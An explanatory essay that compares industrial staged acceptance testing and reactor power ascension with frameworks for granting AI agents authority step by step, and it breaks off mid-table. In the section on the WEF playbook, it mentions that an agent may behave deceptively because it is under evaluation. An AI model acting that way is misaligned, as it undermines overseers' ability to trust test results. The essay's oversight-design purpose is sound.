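# Staged acceptance testing as a model for deploying autonomous AI agents

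## What acceptance tests do, and what an AI agent's authority is

An acceptance test is one that a buyer and a supplier agree on before the buyer starts using a piece of equipment. In heavy industry, one test is rarely enough. The supplier tests the equipment at the factory, the buyer and supplier test it again where it will be used, and the owner then gradually brings it into full service, with someone signing off at each stage. This practice, called staged acceptance testing, is a possible model for deciding how much an organization should let an AI agent do, and when. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with little or no step-by-step direction. Some people would expand an agent's permissions in the same way, one test at a time. Others would adjust permissions continuously as evidence comes in, or would first restrict what the agent can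 access, however well it performs in tests.

Suppose a chemical company orders a control system for a new plant. The system will read several thousand sensors, show the readings to operators, and open valves and start pumps according to a program. A supplier builds the cabinets and writes the program in a workshop that may be on another continent. The company wants to know whether the program closes the right valve when a tank overfills before there is acid in the pipes. But the workshop has no tank or valve, so nobody there can check whether the installers will run the valve's cable to the right terminal.

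The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical and electronic equipment, has written one for this situation, IEC 62381. The current edition, *Automation systems in the process industry* (2024), defines four tests and supplies checklists for them. The tests are meant to show that the system meets its specification, the document that says what it has to do. This is narrower than showing that the plant will run safely, because a system that follows a specification with the wrong alarm pressure will still pass. The standard also has a commercial purpose. Owners, buyers and suppliers spend a long time arguing over who does what, and the IEC wants to give them a common starting point.

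### Four tests in two places

The factory acceptance test comes first, normally at the supplier's premises. The plant isn't attached, so the engineers simulate it. IEC's *Automation systems in the process industry* (2006), the first edition of the standard, describes the customary set-up, in which simulation devices connected to the system's input and output modules supply readings such as a tank level. The engineers then work through the list of tags, the unique labels that identify each sensor and each valve or motor. A sample sheet in that edition covers a single measurement, with a range of 0 to 800 millibar, a low alarm at 152, a high alarm at 712 and a line for a signature. The engineers test the interlocks only after the individual tags. Interlocks are rules that tie tags together, such as one that stops a pump when its tank runs dry. The engineers also create faults deliberately.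 They start the system cold with its back-up batteries removed, and they make one of a pair of redundant controllers fail to see whether the other takes over.

At the factory, an engineer can set every reading to its worst value at the same time without putting anything at risk. No later stage allows this as freely. Faults are also easy to fix at the factory because the people who wrote the program are nearby.

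The factory integration test, which is optional and new in the 2024 edition, joins some or all of the subsystems into one system before they leave the supplier's premises. An ordinary factory test usually replaces the neighbouring equipment with a simulator, which reproduces only the faults its makers thought of. If the real burner controller sends temperatures in Fahrenheit and the main system expects Celsius, each can pass its own test. The integration test can catch the mismatch before the equipment is shipped.

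The site acceptance test takes place after the equipment has been shipped and installed, and shows that the installers have followed the applicable codes, specifications and instructions. IEC's 2006 edition calls for power, earthing and network connections to be in place first; the engineers then switch on the equipment, start the controllers, run diagnostics and load the software. DMC's *Factory Acceptance Testing 101*, a guide from a firm that builds such systems for clients, describes this as the first opportunity to test with hardware that exists only at the customer's facility. A bad earth connection in the new control room, for example, cannot show up before then. The site test also often repeats parts of the factory test, in case something broke in transit.

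The site integration test comes last. It checks that the installed systems work together, which they may fail to do even if each supplier's equipment has passed all its own tests. The 2006 edition assigns this test to the buyer, which makes sense because the systems may come from several suppliers and only the buyer has them all. IEC's examples of such systems include packaged machines with their own controllers, chemical analysers, emergency shut-down systems and the wider factory network.

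The committee draft of the current edition of IEC's *Automation systems in the process industry* (2023) makes the factory, site and site integration tests compulsory for every new automation system. The parties have to complete them, with any open items written down and agreed, before the system goes into operation. Starting up a plant takes more than these tests. A companion standard, IEC's *Commissioning of electrical, instrumentation and control systems in the process industry* (2006), describes a cold phase with water or inert substances, a hot phase with the real chemicals, and a performance test in which the plant runs at its design capacity. Generators and reactors have their own series of steps up to full power.

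### From test plan to certificate

Each of the four tests follows the same cycle, which begins when the buyer and supplier agree on a test plan. DMC recommends that every item in the plan include a step-by-step procedure, an acceptance criterion, the result the testers observed, and evidence files. An acceptance criterion is the result the system must reach to pass. It must be fixed before the test, because a tester who chose it after seeing the result could pass any system. DMC thinks the customer should typically write the plan but admits that its own engineers often do.

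The supplier has to finish its in-house testing and have the reports ready for inspection before the factory test begins. Under the 2006 edition, the supplier then performs the factory test while the buyer watches, though some buyers want to run parts of it themselves.

Whatever fails goes on the open-items list, which engineers call a punch list. IEC's 2024 edition defines it as a list of all problems found, with the corrective action, the party responsible and the date completed. The 2006 edition sorts the items by what has to happen next. The supplier fixes some faults immediately, before testing resumes, and others while the rest of the test continues. More serious faults require repeating the test. The supplier corrects some of the remaining faults before shipment and leaves the rest for the site.

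The factory test counts as complete once the supplier has proven all the necessary functions, except for items that both sides have agreed to leave open. A system can therefore pass with known faults, and what the pass means depends on which faults those are. Leaving a fault open is sensible when it is a missing label, which should not hold up a ship. But the arrangement relies on the buyer to refuse when the fault is serious, and a buyer whose project is three months late has a strong reason to agree.

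After the corrections and a re-check, the parties assemble the report, which contains the signed test documents, a record of the exact hardware and software tested, and a complete back-up. Authorized representatives of the buyer and supplier then sign a certificate. IEC's *Automation systems in the process industry* (2012) kept this rule from the first edition. The signatures cover only the version of the system that was tested, so they do not cover an interlock that somebody rewrites the following week.

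### What the standard leaves out

IEC's 2024 edition has exclusions that matter to anyone borrowing its method. The four tests do not validate safety instrumented systems, the dedicated equipment that performs safety functions such as shutting a process down when it leaves safe limits. Engineers may use the checklists for basic checks on that equipment, but its validation falls under another standard, IEC 61511. The 2024 edition also excludes advanced process control, which is software, often built on a model of the process, that adjusts many variables together instead of holding one reading at its set value. It includes some network checks, but cyber security as a whole falls under IEC 62443. It also omits the systems that track materials through to finished goods, and the pharmaceutical industry has further rules of its own.

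The four tests therefore cover the most predictable layer of the plant. A basic control loop behaves the same way under the same conditions, and engineers can list every tag and try it. The standard excludes advanced process control, which is the part of a plant most like an AI agent because its software works out what to do across many loops at once. It also excludes validation of the equipment that protects the plant when ordinary control fails. Engineers test both under other procedures. An organization that copied only the four tests for its agents would be copying the easier part of a chemical plant's testing.

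### What acceptance changes in a contract

The effect of a signature depends on the contract. The International Federation of Consulting Engineers (FIDIC) publishes standard forms of contract, which Taylor Wessing's *An Introduction to the 2017 FIDIC Suite* (2021) describes as the contract of choice for many international process plant projects. The Yellow Book is the form for plant that the contractor both designs and builds. FIDIC's training slides (2023) set out a sequence much like the engineers' own: inspection during off-site manufacture, tests on completion, and tests after completion.

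Fenwick Elliott's *Taking over* explains that under the 2017 forms, completion essentially means the date stated in the Taking-Over Certificate. The wording that i-law's *FIDIC RED BOOK* prints from the sister form for construction makes the contractor fully responsible for the care of the works until then, and the owner responsible afterwards. A fire in the control room is thus, with exceptions, the contractor's loss before that date and the owner's after it. The owner also commonly holds back a share of each payment, half of which falls due after taking over and the rest after a period for repairs.

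That period starts with the certificate. Godwin (2020), in *Defects After Taking Over, Acceptance of the Works and Unfulfilled Obligations*, uses the contract's term for it, the defects notification period, during which the contractor still has a contractual duty to finish outstanding work and repair defects. The contractor's liability for hidden (latent) defects in plant lasts longer, ending two years after that period, subject to exceptions, according to Clyde & Co's *FIDIC Quick Reference Guide Yellow Book 2017*.

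Because so much depends on the date of the certificate, the contractor wants it issued early and the owner wants the faults found first. The tests are valuable partly because these interests conflict. A company that builds, tests and accepts an AI agent for its own use has no opposing party.

### Capability, authority and autonomy

In the workshop, the control system's command to close a valve went to a simulator. On site, the same program issues the same command and a real valve closes, because the company has changed what the program can control. The same distinction between a program and what it can control applies to AI agents.

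An agent's capability is what it is able to do. Its authority is what an organization permits it to do, such as read, write, spend, send, delete or commit the organization to something. Its autonomy is how much it does without a person directing or approving each step.

Suppose a retailer tests an agent on a copy of its customer database, and the agent finds duplicate entries and deletes them correctly. The retailer then gives it a read-only account on the real database. The agent is still capable of deleting a record, but it lacks the authority, so the command will fail. Next the retailer allows deletions if a clerk approves each one. This increases the agent's authority, but its autonomy in deleting remains low. Meanwhile, the agent is allowed to search the records all night unsupervised, a task that gives it a good deal of autonomy but requires very little authority.

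A ban can also exist without technical enforcement. If the retailer gives the agent an account that can delete records and a written instruction not to, the agent has no permission to delete them, but only its own compliance protects them. By contrast, a control system with no cable to a valve cannot move the valve, whatever its program contains.

Tests provide evidence about what an agent can do and how it uses that capability, but they do not by themselves give the agent any authority. To grant authority, an organization needs a gate, which is a decision, based on specified evidence, about whether to move the agent to a stage with more authority.

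### A proposed correspondence

The engineering steps need some adjustment for agents. DMC sometimes merges the factory and site tests on software-only projects, which is reasonable when testing at the site would reveal little new. For an agent, the site adds a lot, including the customer's records and the unwritten habits of its staff, so there is a case for keeping the two tests separate. The customer can run the site test as shadow running, in which the agent makes decisions on real cases without those decisions taking effect, and people compare them with what the staff did.

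Versions are harder to manage. The supplier of a control system ships the cabinet it tested, but the supplier of an AI agent may run the underlying model on its own computers and replace it after the customer has signed. The customer would then need a record of the model, instructions and tools it tested. It would also need re-acceptance after a change, repeating some or all of the tests before the agent keeps or regains its authority. Coverage is harder still, because engineers can list every tag in a plant but nobody can list every request an agent will meet.

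The correspondence in the table is therefore an untested proposal. The long use of staged testing in process plants is a reason to try it on agents, but it does not prove that an agent that passes one step will behave well at the next. Energization, in the fourth row, means connecting equipment to live power.

| Engineering step | What the step adds | Proposed counterpart for an AI agent | Authority the agent holds |
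|---|---|---|---|
| Factory acceptance test, with the optional factory integration test | Evidence that the system meets its specification, mostly with simulated signals | Supplier's evaluation: set tasks with simulated tools | None in the customer's systems |
| Site acceptance test | Evidence from the customer's own installation | Test in the customer's systems without live effect, for example by shadow running | Read only |
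| Site integration test | Evidence that separate systems work together | Test with connected systems, using test copies of the databases and programs the agent will deal with | Write, in the test copies only |
| Energization and first operation | Experience with real power or real chemicals, within limits | First limited live authority: a few reversible actions, under a cap, with a person approving them | A small set of live actions |
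| Full service after the performance test | Operation at design capacity | Full authority for the task that the organization has defined | Whatever the task requires, and nothing beyond it |

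## How generators and reactors are brought to full power in steps

Factory and site tests end before a plant does any real work. A power station then has to connect to a grid that other people are already using, and a nuclear reactor has to start a chain reaction that can't be tested in a factory. Owners do both in steps. In Europe, the grid operator gives the owner of a new generator permission for each step. In the United States, a reactor's owner decides when to raise the power, and government inspectors check how it reached the decision.

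### Connecting a generator to the grid

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/631* (2016) sorts generators into types A to D and sets the rules for connecting each type to the grid in the European Union. The owner of a type A unit, the smallest kind, only has to submit an installation document. Owners of type B and C units submit a fuller file, and the grid operator replies with a single final approval. Type D covers the largest units and those that connect at high voltage. Their owners need three successive approvals, called operational notifications, and a fourth kind applies if the plant later falls short of the requirements.

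The energisation notification lets the owner use the grid connection to power the wind farm's own cables, transformers and auxiliary equipment, but the farm may not generate yet. The owner needs little evidence for this step, but it must first agree with the grid operator on the protection settings at the connection point, which determine when and how fast a circuit breaker opens. The agreement has to come first because a short circuit in a new cable can affect the neighbours as soon as the cable is live.

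The interim notification lets the farm generate for a limited time. The operator can ask for an itemised statement of compliance, technical data, equipment certificates, simulation models, studies of the farm's expected behaviour in steady running and during disturbances, and details of the owner's planned tests. At this stage the owner supplies a simulation of how the farm rides through a drop in voltage, because nobody can measure this before the farm has run.

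The final notification removes the time limit. Before the operator issues it, the owner has to resolve every incompatibility found at the interim stage and update its models and studies with values measured in tests during that stage.

That period can last at most 24 months, and the operator may set a shorter one. The owner can get an extension only if it has made substantial progress and identifies what is still outstanding. To go past 24 months, it must ask for a derogation, a formal exemption. Some owners do reach the limit. A register kept by ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, lists requests from the Polish wind farms Krasin and Kowalewo to keep their interim status for longer. Without a deadline, an owner would have little reason to fix faults and could sell electricity for years with them unresolved.

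Britain kept its own version of the regulation when it left the EU. NESO's *Compliance Process*, a guide from the country's electricity system operator, describes the steps there. The interim notification comes with a schedule of unresolved issues, which the owner must clear before it can get the final notification. It may also restrict operation, for example by capping the farm's output until the owner repairs a controller. For offshore wind farms, NESO splits the interim stage in two. Part A lets the owner commission the equipment that supports the grid's voltage, and Part B lets the farm export energy for the first time.

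The owner submits its evidence six months before connection and a final version three months before, and gives 28 days' notice before it synchronises with the grid. It also signs a certificate of its own compliance at every stage. NESO therefore relies heavily on evidence from the party seeking permission, although engineers from NESO and the transmission company review the file, and NESO witnesses some of the tests at certain sites.

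### When a working generator falls short

Suppose the farm's voltage controller fails two years after the farm gets its final notification. The European rules require the owner to tell the grid operator immediately, as they do when a significant modification temporarily affects the plant's performance. If the owner expects the problem to last more than three months, it applies for a limited operational notification. The notification specifies the unresolved issues, who must solve them and by when, and an expiry date no more than 12 months away.

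The limited notification suspends the final notification only for the items it covers. The owner keeps its approval for everything else, so if a voltage controller fails, the owner does not have to prove again that the rest of the farm works. If the limited notification expires before the repair is finished, the grid operator may refuse to let the farm run, and the final notification then becomes invalid.

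NESO adds intermediate deadlines. An owner that has not fixed the fault within 28 days of reporting it must investigate the cause and remedy for up to 56 days. If the fault remains after that, NESO issues a limited notification lasting up to 12 months. The first two periods total 84 days, close to the three months in the regulation. An owner can lose its connection over a severe fault. NESO also issues a limited notification when an owner plans to modify its plant, and the owner then repeats the compliance process, much as an AI agent might need new tests after a change.

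The EU is replacing the 2016 regulation, mainly because more and more generators and batteries connect through electronic converters, and the grid needs different behaviour from them. ACER (2023) recommended amendments, and the Commission published a draft on 8 July 2026. *Nettkode om nettilknytning av generatorer (revisjon)* (2026), an entry on Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law, lists the draft as repealing the old text. The old text was still in force during that summer's consultation, according to *Review of the Network Code on requirements for grid connection of generators* (2026), the response from BDEW, a German energy industry association. In *Wind & Solar Track*, a conference abstract from the association of European transmission operators, Giner Folqués expected the new version to take effect at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

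### Starting a reactor

A faulty wind farm can be disconnected, but a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects a longer series of tests. *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), usually known as Regulatory Guide 1.68, describes a test programme that NRC staff will accept. The guide is not binding, and an owner that can justify another method may propose it.

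Most of the testing time comes before any fuel enters the reactor. Owners have typically allowed at least nine months for these preoperational tests and three for the start-up that follows. Engineers test pumps, valves, instruments, emergency cooling and the system that shuts the reactor down. Where practical, they also simulate equipment failures that could reasonably occur during the plant's life.

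Loading fuel brings the core closer to criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. Physicists track this with k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. While k is below 1, the reaction would die out without a separate source of neutrons. With one in the core, detectors show a steady count roughly proportional to 1/(1 − k). If the count is 10 per second when k is 0.90, it will be about 20 at 0.95 and 50 at 0.98. Engineers plot the inverse of the count, which falls towards zero as k approaches 1. By extending the line to zero, they can estimate how much more fuel would make the core critical while it is still safely below that point.

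The NRC wants the owner to prepare predictions for the loading steps and to decide in advance what it will do if the measurements differ. The same applies to first criticality. The owner predicts the position of the neutron-absorbing control rods and, in a pressurized-water reactor, the concentration of boron, another absorber, in the cooling water. All the systems needed to protect the plant must be working before the operators begin. The operators then approach criticality slowly enough that the neutron level takes at least about 30 seconds to grow by a factor of 2.7.

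Low-power testing follows, normally below 5 percent of full power. It includes checks that the engineers could not finish earlier because the reactor was not yet producing heat. Power then rises in stages, with hold points where work stops until named people have reviewed the results and approved the next step. For pressurized-water reactors, whose cooling water is kept under too much pressure to boil, the NRC recommends hold points at about 25, 50 and 75 percent. Boiling-water reactors have hold points at set combinations of power and water flow.

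Mistakes in a reactor's design or construction are easier to repair if they are found at low power, because a reactor that has run less contains fewer radioactive fission products and is easier for people to get into.

At each stage, engineers compare the plant's response with a prediction. The NRC asks them to base that prediction on real or expected values, such as actual flow rates, rather than on the pessimistic assumptions of accident analysis. A plant could easily do better than a pessimistic prediction even if the engineers misunderstood how the plant worked.

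In February 2023, NRC staff reviewed *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* and decided to revise it, merging it with two related guides and aligning it with newer international standards. They had no complaint about its technical content. They planned to publish a draft by mid-2024, but the 2013 revision still appears to be the latest.

### Five checks before raising the power

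An older document shows what a hold point involves. NRC's *Power Level Plateau Data Review* (1980), also called Inspection Procedure 72600, tells inspectors what to examine when a pressurized-water reactor has finished its tests at 25 percent. Before the power goes up, they have to confirm that:

1. The owner has completed all the tests at the present level.
2. The owner has evaluated and resolved every anomaly.
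3. The owner has reviewed the licence requirements that apply at the next level and has put them fully into effect.
4. The owner has surveyed the core and the plant, including the distribution of neutrons, the reactor's heat balance and any leakage, to make sure that the increase and the new level will be safe.
5. The owner has extrapolated the results so far, compared them with the predicted performance, and concluded that it is reasonable and prudent to continue to at least the next level.

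A simplified example shows why the extrapolation matters. Suppose the hottest part of the fuel may produce no more than 13 kilowatts per foot of rod. The designers predict 2.8 at quarter power, and the engineers measure 3.5. The measurement is nowhere near the limit, so a test that only compared the two would pass. But four times 3.5 is 14, which would be over the limit at full power, whereas the designers had expected 11.2. The engineers have found the problem while the reactor is producing a quarter of its heat. (Real cores do not scale quite so neatly, because the fuel and water also change temperature.)

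To justify raising the power, the owner needs good results at the current level and has to understand what produced them well enough to predict what will happen at the next level.

### Watts Bar 2

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public utility, started its second reactor at Watts Bar in 2016. TVA's *Initial Startup Report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016) describes the startup in unusual detail. TVA followed an earlier revision of Guide 1.68 and stopped mainly at 30, 50 and 75 percent of full power, with further tests at 90 percent. After each major stage, a group from operations, engineering, fuel management, the test team and the reactor's designer, Westinghouse, reviewed the results, and the plant manager approved the move to the next stage. The manager of the test programme chaired the review group, so it was not fully independent of the people it was reviewing.

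TVA also sorted its criteria by how serious it would be to miss them. Engineers treated a missed acceptance criterion as a safety matter and might stop testing, but if the plant missed a review criterion, they could carry on after recording the difference and examine it as well. In one test, for example, they changed the plant's output abruptly to see how it recovered. The steam pressure fell 28.5 pounds per square inch too far, which was more than the 25 the review criterion allowed, so TVA filed a report and continued testing.

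| Step at Watts Bar 2 | Date completed | Some of the trouble on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel loading | 8 December 2015 | Debris on two fuel assemblies |
| First criticality | 23 May 2016 | Leaking valve, failed temperature sensors, repairs to a back-up pump and the protection system |
| 30 percent | 16 June 2016 | Turbine noise, steam leaks, a turbine valve that failed open |
| 50 percent | 16 July 2016 | Loss of a pump supplying the steam generators, another steam leak |
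| 75 percent | 29 July 2016 | Fault in the turbine controls, vibrating drain line |
| 90 percent | 29 August 2016 | Overheating generator part, slowing pump |
| 100 percent | 6 October 2016 | Transformer fire |

Very little of this trouble came from the nuclear physics. TVA finished the physics tests on the day of first criticality and met all the criteria. A research group that included TVA, Westinghouse and Oak Ridge National Laboratory had simulated the start-up three months beforehand, and *Watts Bar Unit 2 Startup Results* (2017) describes the group's predictions as very close to TVA's measurements. But no simulation of the core could have predicted the failure of the turbine valve, which caused an automatic shutdown 47 minutes after the plant had reconnected to the grid. Two other equipment faults, the loss of the pump and the fire, each caused another automatic shutdown.

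The shutdown system worked each time, and TVA had tested it before relying on it. In January, four months before first criticality, the engineers checked that they could open the reactor's trip breakers. Opening them cuts the power holding up the control rods, which then fall into the core. In May, with the plant hot, the engineers timed the drop of all 57 rods. Two of the times were more than two standard deviations from the average, so the engineers dropped those rods three more times and got consistent results. Chance alone would put two or three of the 57 times that far from the average, but repeating the drops was an easy way to rule out a real defect.

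TVA later triggered shutdowns deliberately as well. Larson's *Watts Bar Unit 2 Nuclear Plant Completes Power Ascension Testing* lists more than 40 required tests, including intentional trips of the reactor and the turbine. One of the planned tests was a shutdown from full power, but TVA used data from the shutdown caused by the transformer fire instead.

TVA responded to some failed tests by revising the acceptance criteria. The control rod position indicators failed parts of their test, then passed after TVA and Westinghouse reconsidered and rewrote the requirement and amended the plant's safety documents. TVA also started a design change to relax the criterion for a replacement temperature sensor that had responded too slowly. Such a change can be correct if the original number was wrong, but a project under pressure might also relax a number that was right. TVA had a written record to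 support its decisions and, for the rod indicators, a technical review by the designer.

At full power, the average temperature in one of the plant's cooling loops missed its acceptance criterion, but TVA judged that this raised no safety concern. Three channels of a system that detects loose metal in the cooling circuit had been out of service since May and were still on the open-items list when testing ended, along with a bracing job and a faulty pressure transmitter.

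Government inspectors watched some of the last tests, including a shutdown of the reactor from outside the control room. They also checked a 25 percent sample of the data sheets for the test results they reviewed. NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant Unit 2 Construction* (2016), which covers August to October, reports no findings. The start-up ran more than three months later than TVA had budgeted, according to *Watts Bar power ascension tests completed*, a report in the local Times Free Press. Repairs caused most of the delay recorded in TVA's chronology, and the plant would have needed many of them under any schedule.

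### Rules that could transfer to AI agents

Several of these rules would also make sense for AI agents. The NRC asks owners to arrange the start-up tests so that the plant's safety never depends entirely on untested equipment. Suppose a retailer wants to let an agent issue refunds, with a daily cap and a switch that cuts off its access. The cap and the switch are also software, and either may be faulty. The retailer should try to get refunds past the cap while the agent is still working with test accounts. Otherwise it may find out only after paying real refunds that the cap doesn't count those in other currencies.

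The retailer should also write down what counts as a pass before it looks at the results. Judging by Watts Bar, a flat ban on changing the criteria afterwards would be hard to keep, because some turn out to be mistaken. A more realistic rule would let the retailer change a criterion only if it records the reason, gets approval from somebody outside the test team, and then checks against the new criterion.

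The interim notification is a good model for a trial period. It permits particular activities, lists what is still wrong and expires on a known date. Many software permissions do none of these. An employee grants an agent access for a pilot project, the project goes well enough, and a year later the access remains because nobody had a reason to remove it. If the access expired after, say, 60 days, somebody would have to request it again and explain what had been done about the faults still open.

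The retailer also needs a way to reduce the agent's authority without switching it off. If the only choices are full access and none, managers will hesitate to act on a moderate problem, because stopping the agent also stops the refunds. With something like a limited notification, the retailer could make the agent send refunds above $50 to a clerk while it continues to issue smaller ones. The comparison is limited, though, because reducing the agent's authority prevents the next bad refund but does not recover money already paid out.

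The rule about predicting the next step is the hardest to transfer. A reactor has the same core at 50 percent power as at 25 percent, and well-tested equations connect the two states. If the retailer raises the agent's refund limit from $50 to $5,000, the agent will deal with different customers who have more complicated complaints, and it will attract fraudsters who would not have bothered for $50. Nobody has an equation for predicting the error rate at the higher limit from the error rate at the lower one. There is also no equivalent of the neutron count, which engineers use to see that a reactor is approaching criticality before it gets there.

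The retailer can still forecast how often staff will overturn the agent's decisions on new large refund requests. It could run the agent on last year's requests, without issuing any refunds, and use the results to estimate the rate. If it expects 2 percent and gets 6, it should stop and find out why, even if 6 percent is within the acceptable range. But the forecast would rest on past cases and judgement, and next year's fraud may look nothing like last year's, so a match would be weaker evidence than a match at Watts Bar.

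Good predictions of how the core would behave did not prevent the pump failures or the fire at Watts Bar. TVA got through those because the shutdown system worked. A company that cannot predict its agent's behavior nearly as well has to rely more on its own system for shutting the agent down, and has reason to take smaller steps than a reactor's jump from 25 to 50 percent power.

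## The case for granting authority in stages

Supporters of gates complain that many companies never explicitly decide what an agent may do in a particular department with particular accounts. This decision is harder than finding out what the agent is able to do, which a company can learn by testing it. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026), a guide for heads of computer security, cites a survey on the use of generative AI for security work. In the survey, 41 percent of organizations used it under a strict policy, and another 39 percent used it informally, with no policy. Zeltser points out that a team with no record of what its AI is allowed to do can find out only by checking each tool's settings and asking the people who configured it.

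Supporters therefore want a written reason for every permission. If a retailer lets an agent issue refunds because it handled 500 test refunds correctly, the retailer should record that result and the version tested. When the supplier replaces the model, anyone who reads the record can see that the reason no longer holds. Zeltser's summary of the guide for SANS, a security training organization, treats a significant model change as grounds for reopening the decision.

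They also want the pass mark fixed before anyone sees the results. This matters more for agents than for ordinary software. *System Acceptance Testing*, a control from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, notes that an application built on a language model may word its answer differently each time, and that a pass rate below 100 percent is likely to be acceptable. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance how many failures are acceptable, and which ones. Otherwise managers can call 94 correct refunds out of 100 good or bad depending on whether they want to launch.

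An agent will also make mistakes that no test revealed. Granting authority in stages limits the damage, because the agent makes many of these mistakes while it can do little harm. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, recommends starting with work where errors have small consequences and staff can reverse them. Sometimes a company can make a mistake less harmful instead of forbidding the action. Zeltser's example is an agent that removes phishing messages from mailboxes. If it deletes a legitimate message, the message may be lost for good, but if it moves the message to a quarantine folder, an administrator can restore it.

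The playbook compares granting an agent authority in stages to taking on an employee, who also gets more responsibility as trust grows. The World Economic Forum acknowledges that the comparison has limits because an agent has no moral responsibility and no reputation to lose, so the company's controls have to make up for both.

### The World Economic Forum's authorization profile

The playbook's main proposal is a document called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. Each profile covers one agent system in one workflow, so a company that uses the same agent for refunds and for purchasing needs two. If several agents work together, the profile covers them as a group, and an agent that directs others cannot pass on authority it does not have. The profile has seven sections, A to G. For example, a retailer might fill in a profile for an agent that will issue refunds.

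Section A covers identity and scope. The retailer writes down what the agent is for, what lies outside its job and when it must hand a case to a person. The scope might include refunds for returned goods and exclude injury claims. The retailer also names a deployment owner, who is accountable for the results.

Section B describes the workflow from end to end, the users, the connected systems, the kinds of data and the countries involved. The retailer also assigns the agent one of three context tiers. The lowest is for agents that stay inside one organization, and the highest is for agents that deal with other organizations across several platforms, with no central authority over them.

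In Section C, the retailer defines the agent's authority by sorting its actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. Looking up an order might be permitted, a refund conditional on a clerk's approval, and a change to a customer's bank details prohibited. The retailer also keeps a register of consequential events, those with a significant legal, financial, safety or similar effect. For each event, the register lists why it matters, whether it can be reversed, what check comes first, who approves it and where a disputed case goes. The check can be a fixed rule in software, such as one that blocks a second refund on the same order.

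Section D requires a technical control to enforce each limit in section C, so just instructing the agent to leave bank details alone would not be enough. The World Economic Forum adds that no critical limit may depend solely on another AI system watching the agent.

Section E holds the evidence. The retailer assigns a risk tier, which determines how much assurance it needs. It then uses that level of assurance to set the tests, the pass marks for release and the separate criteria for giving the agent more authority later. The tests should cover usefulness as well as safety, for example whether the agent is as accurate as the clerks and saves more than it costs to run.

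Section F is a running record of monitoring, incidents and changes, like an open-items list kept for as long as the agent works. Section G contains the sign-offs, the dates of future reviews and the events that require a new authorization.

### What it takes to pass each gate

The retailer fills in the profile over three phases, each ending in a gate. In the first phase, system design and assessment, it completes sections A to C and designs the controls and tests for D and E. It passes the gate when the deployment owner and a separate risk owner have approved the draft, the planned system can enforce every limit, and the minimum evidence required for release is written down. The retailer therefore sets the release criteria before the agent takes the release tests.

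In the second phase, prepare and deploy, engineers build the controls and run the agent in a sandbox, a copy of the working environment that blocks irreversible actions. They give it ambiguous requests, failing tools and deliberate attacks. The playbook also tells them to allow for the possibility that an agent behaves deceptively because it is under evaluation. Staff rehearse pausing the agent, cutting off its access and undoing its work. The conditions for going live are then:

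- the agent cannot get round the controls in normal operation;
- the results meet the pass marks for the risk tier, and the record ties them to a specific version;
- monitoring, alerts and the procedure for incidents are working;
- the deployment owner and the risk owner have signed, together with security or compliance staff if the tier calls for them.

The agent starts live work with conservative settings, but the playbook does not require shadow running between the sandbox and live work. The World Economic Forum admits that a sandbox cannot fully reproduce real conditions, so a retailer that followed the playbook exactly could discover the differences only once the agent was dealing with real customers. Adding shadow running would take little effort.

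The third phase, monitor and improve, lasts as long as the agent is in use. Unlike a hold point, its gate doesn't require anything to stop. The retailer meets the gate's requirements as long as it can reconstruct what the agent did, records every material change and carries out its reviews on time. In practice, this gate resembles continuous supervision, which others propose as an alternative to gates.

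An agent should get more authority only after new evidence and a new authorization. If the retailer wants to drop the clerk's approval for refunds under $50, it needs new test results that meet the criteria in section E, stable behaviour in live operation, and new signatures in section G. An incident, a drift in behaviour, a new tool or a new country also requires a new authorization, and the retailer can reduce the agent's authority as well as expand it. When the retailer retires the agent, it disables the agent's credentials and hands its tasks to somebody else.

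The playbook calls for time-limited tool access and scheduled reviews. It doesn't specify that the whole authorization lapses if the retailer skips a review, whereas a wind farm's interim notification expires on a set date.

### How other schemes divide up authority

Several other schemes rest on the same idea but differ on what a company should approve. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) gives each agent a readiness level. At level 0, the agent works only in a sandbox; at level 1, it finds and summarizes information; at level 2, it prepares actions for a person to approve; at level 3, it carries out limited actions itself; and at level 4, it runs approved workflows under continuous monitoring. Sure thinks most companies should begin at levels 1 and 2.

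However, a single level for a whole agent can hide differences between its actions. The phishing agent can safely read every mailbox on its own and still need permission for each deletion. Zeltser therefore sets a level for each kind of action (read, write, send, spend or delete). The scale runs from a person doing all the work to an agent that acts alone and has its actions audited later. Zeltser thinks the biggest jump comes in the middle, where the agent first acts without a person approving each action.

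Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe the system at the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work. They grade what an agent can do from C1 to C5 and what it may do from A1 to A5. At A1 the agent acts only when a person calls it, and at A2 it advises. At A3 it acts under supervision, at A4 it pursues a goal within fixed limits without anyone approving the steps, and at A5 it runs an operation under policies people wrote beforehand. An agent's capability determines only the highest level of permission it can have, so a C4 agent may work at A4 or lower, depending on the risk. They expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

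*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) requires three things before an agent is ready, even if it is capable and has an acceptable risk score: evidence that the technology can support the use, permission under law, contract and company policy, and a decision by an accountable person to accept the remaining risk. None of these implies the others. In the paper's example, a fictional bank has reliable payment systems but has never tested them with an AI assistant attached, so it authorizes engineering and testing but no live use. If the assistant later qualifies, it may prepare payments, but the customer must approve each one.

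Staff may narrow or suspend an agent's activity as a protective measure, but expanding it requires a new decision. This difference is sensible because a mistaken reduction causes some inconvenience, while a mistaken expansion may lose a customer's savings.

IMDA, the Singapore government authority that oversees the information and media industries, has published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework separates the range of actions an agent can take from its freedom to decide how to act, and lists factors that raise the risk, such as access to sensitive data, irreversible actions and exposure to outside systems. The ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates the first version to 22 January. Version 1.5, the latest, followed on 20 May after comments from more than 60 companies.

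| Scheme | Unit of authority | Evidence required | Is any threshold a number? | Who approves | Expiry or reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
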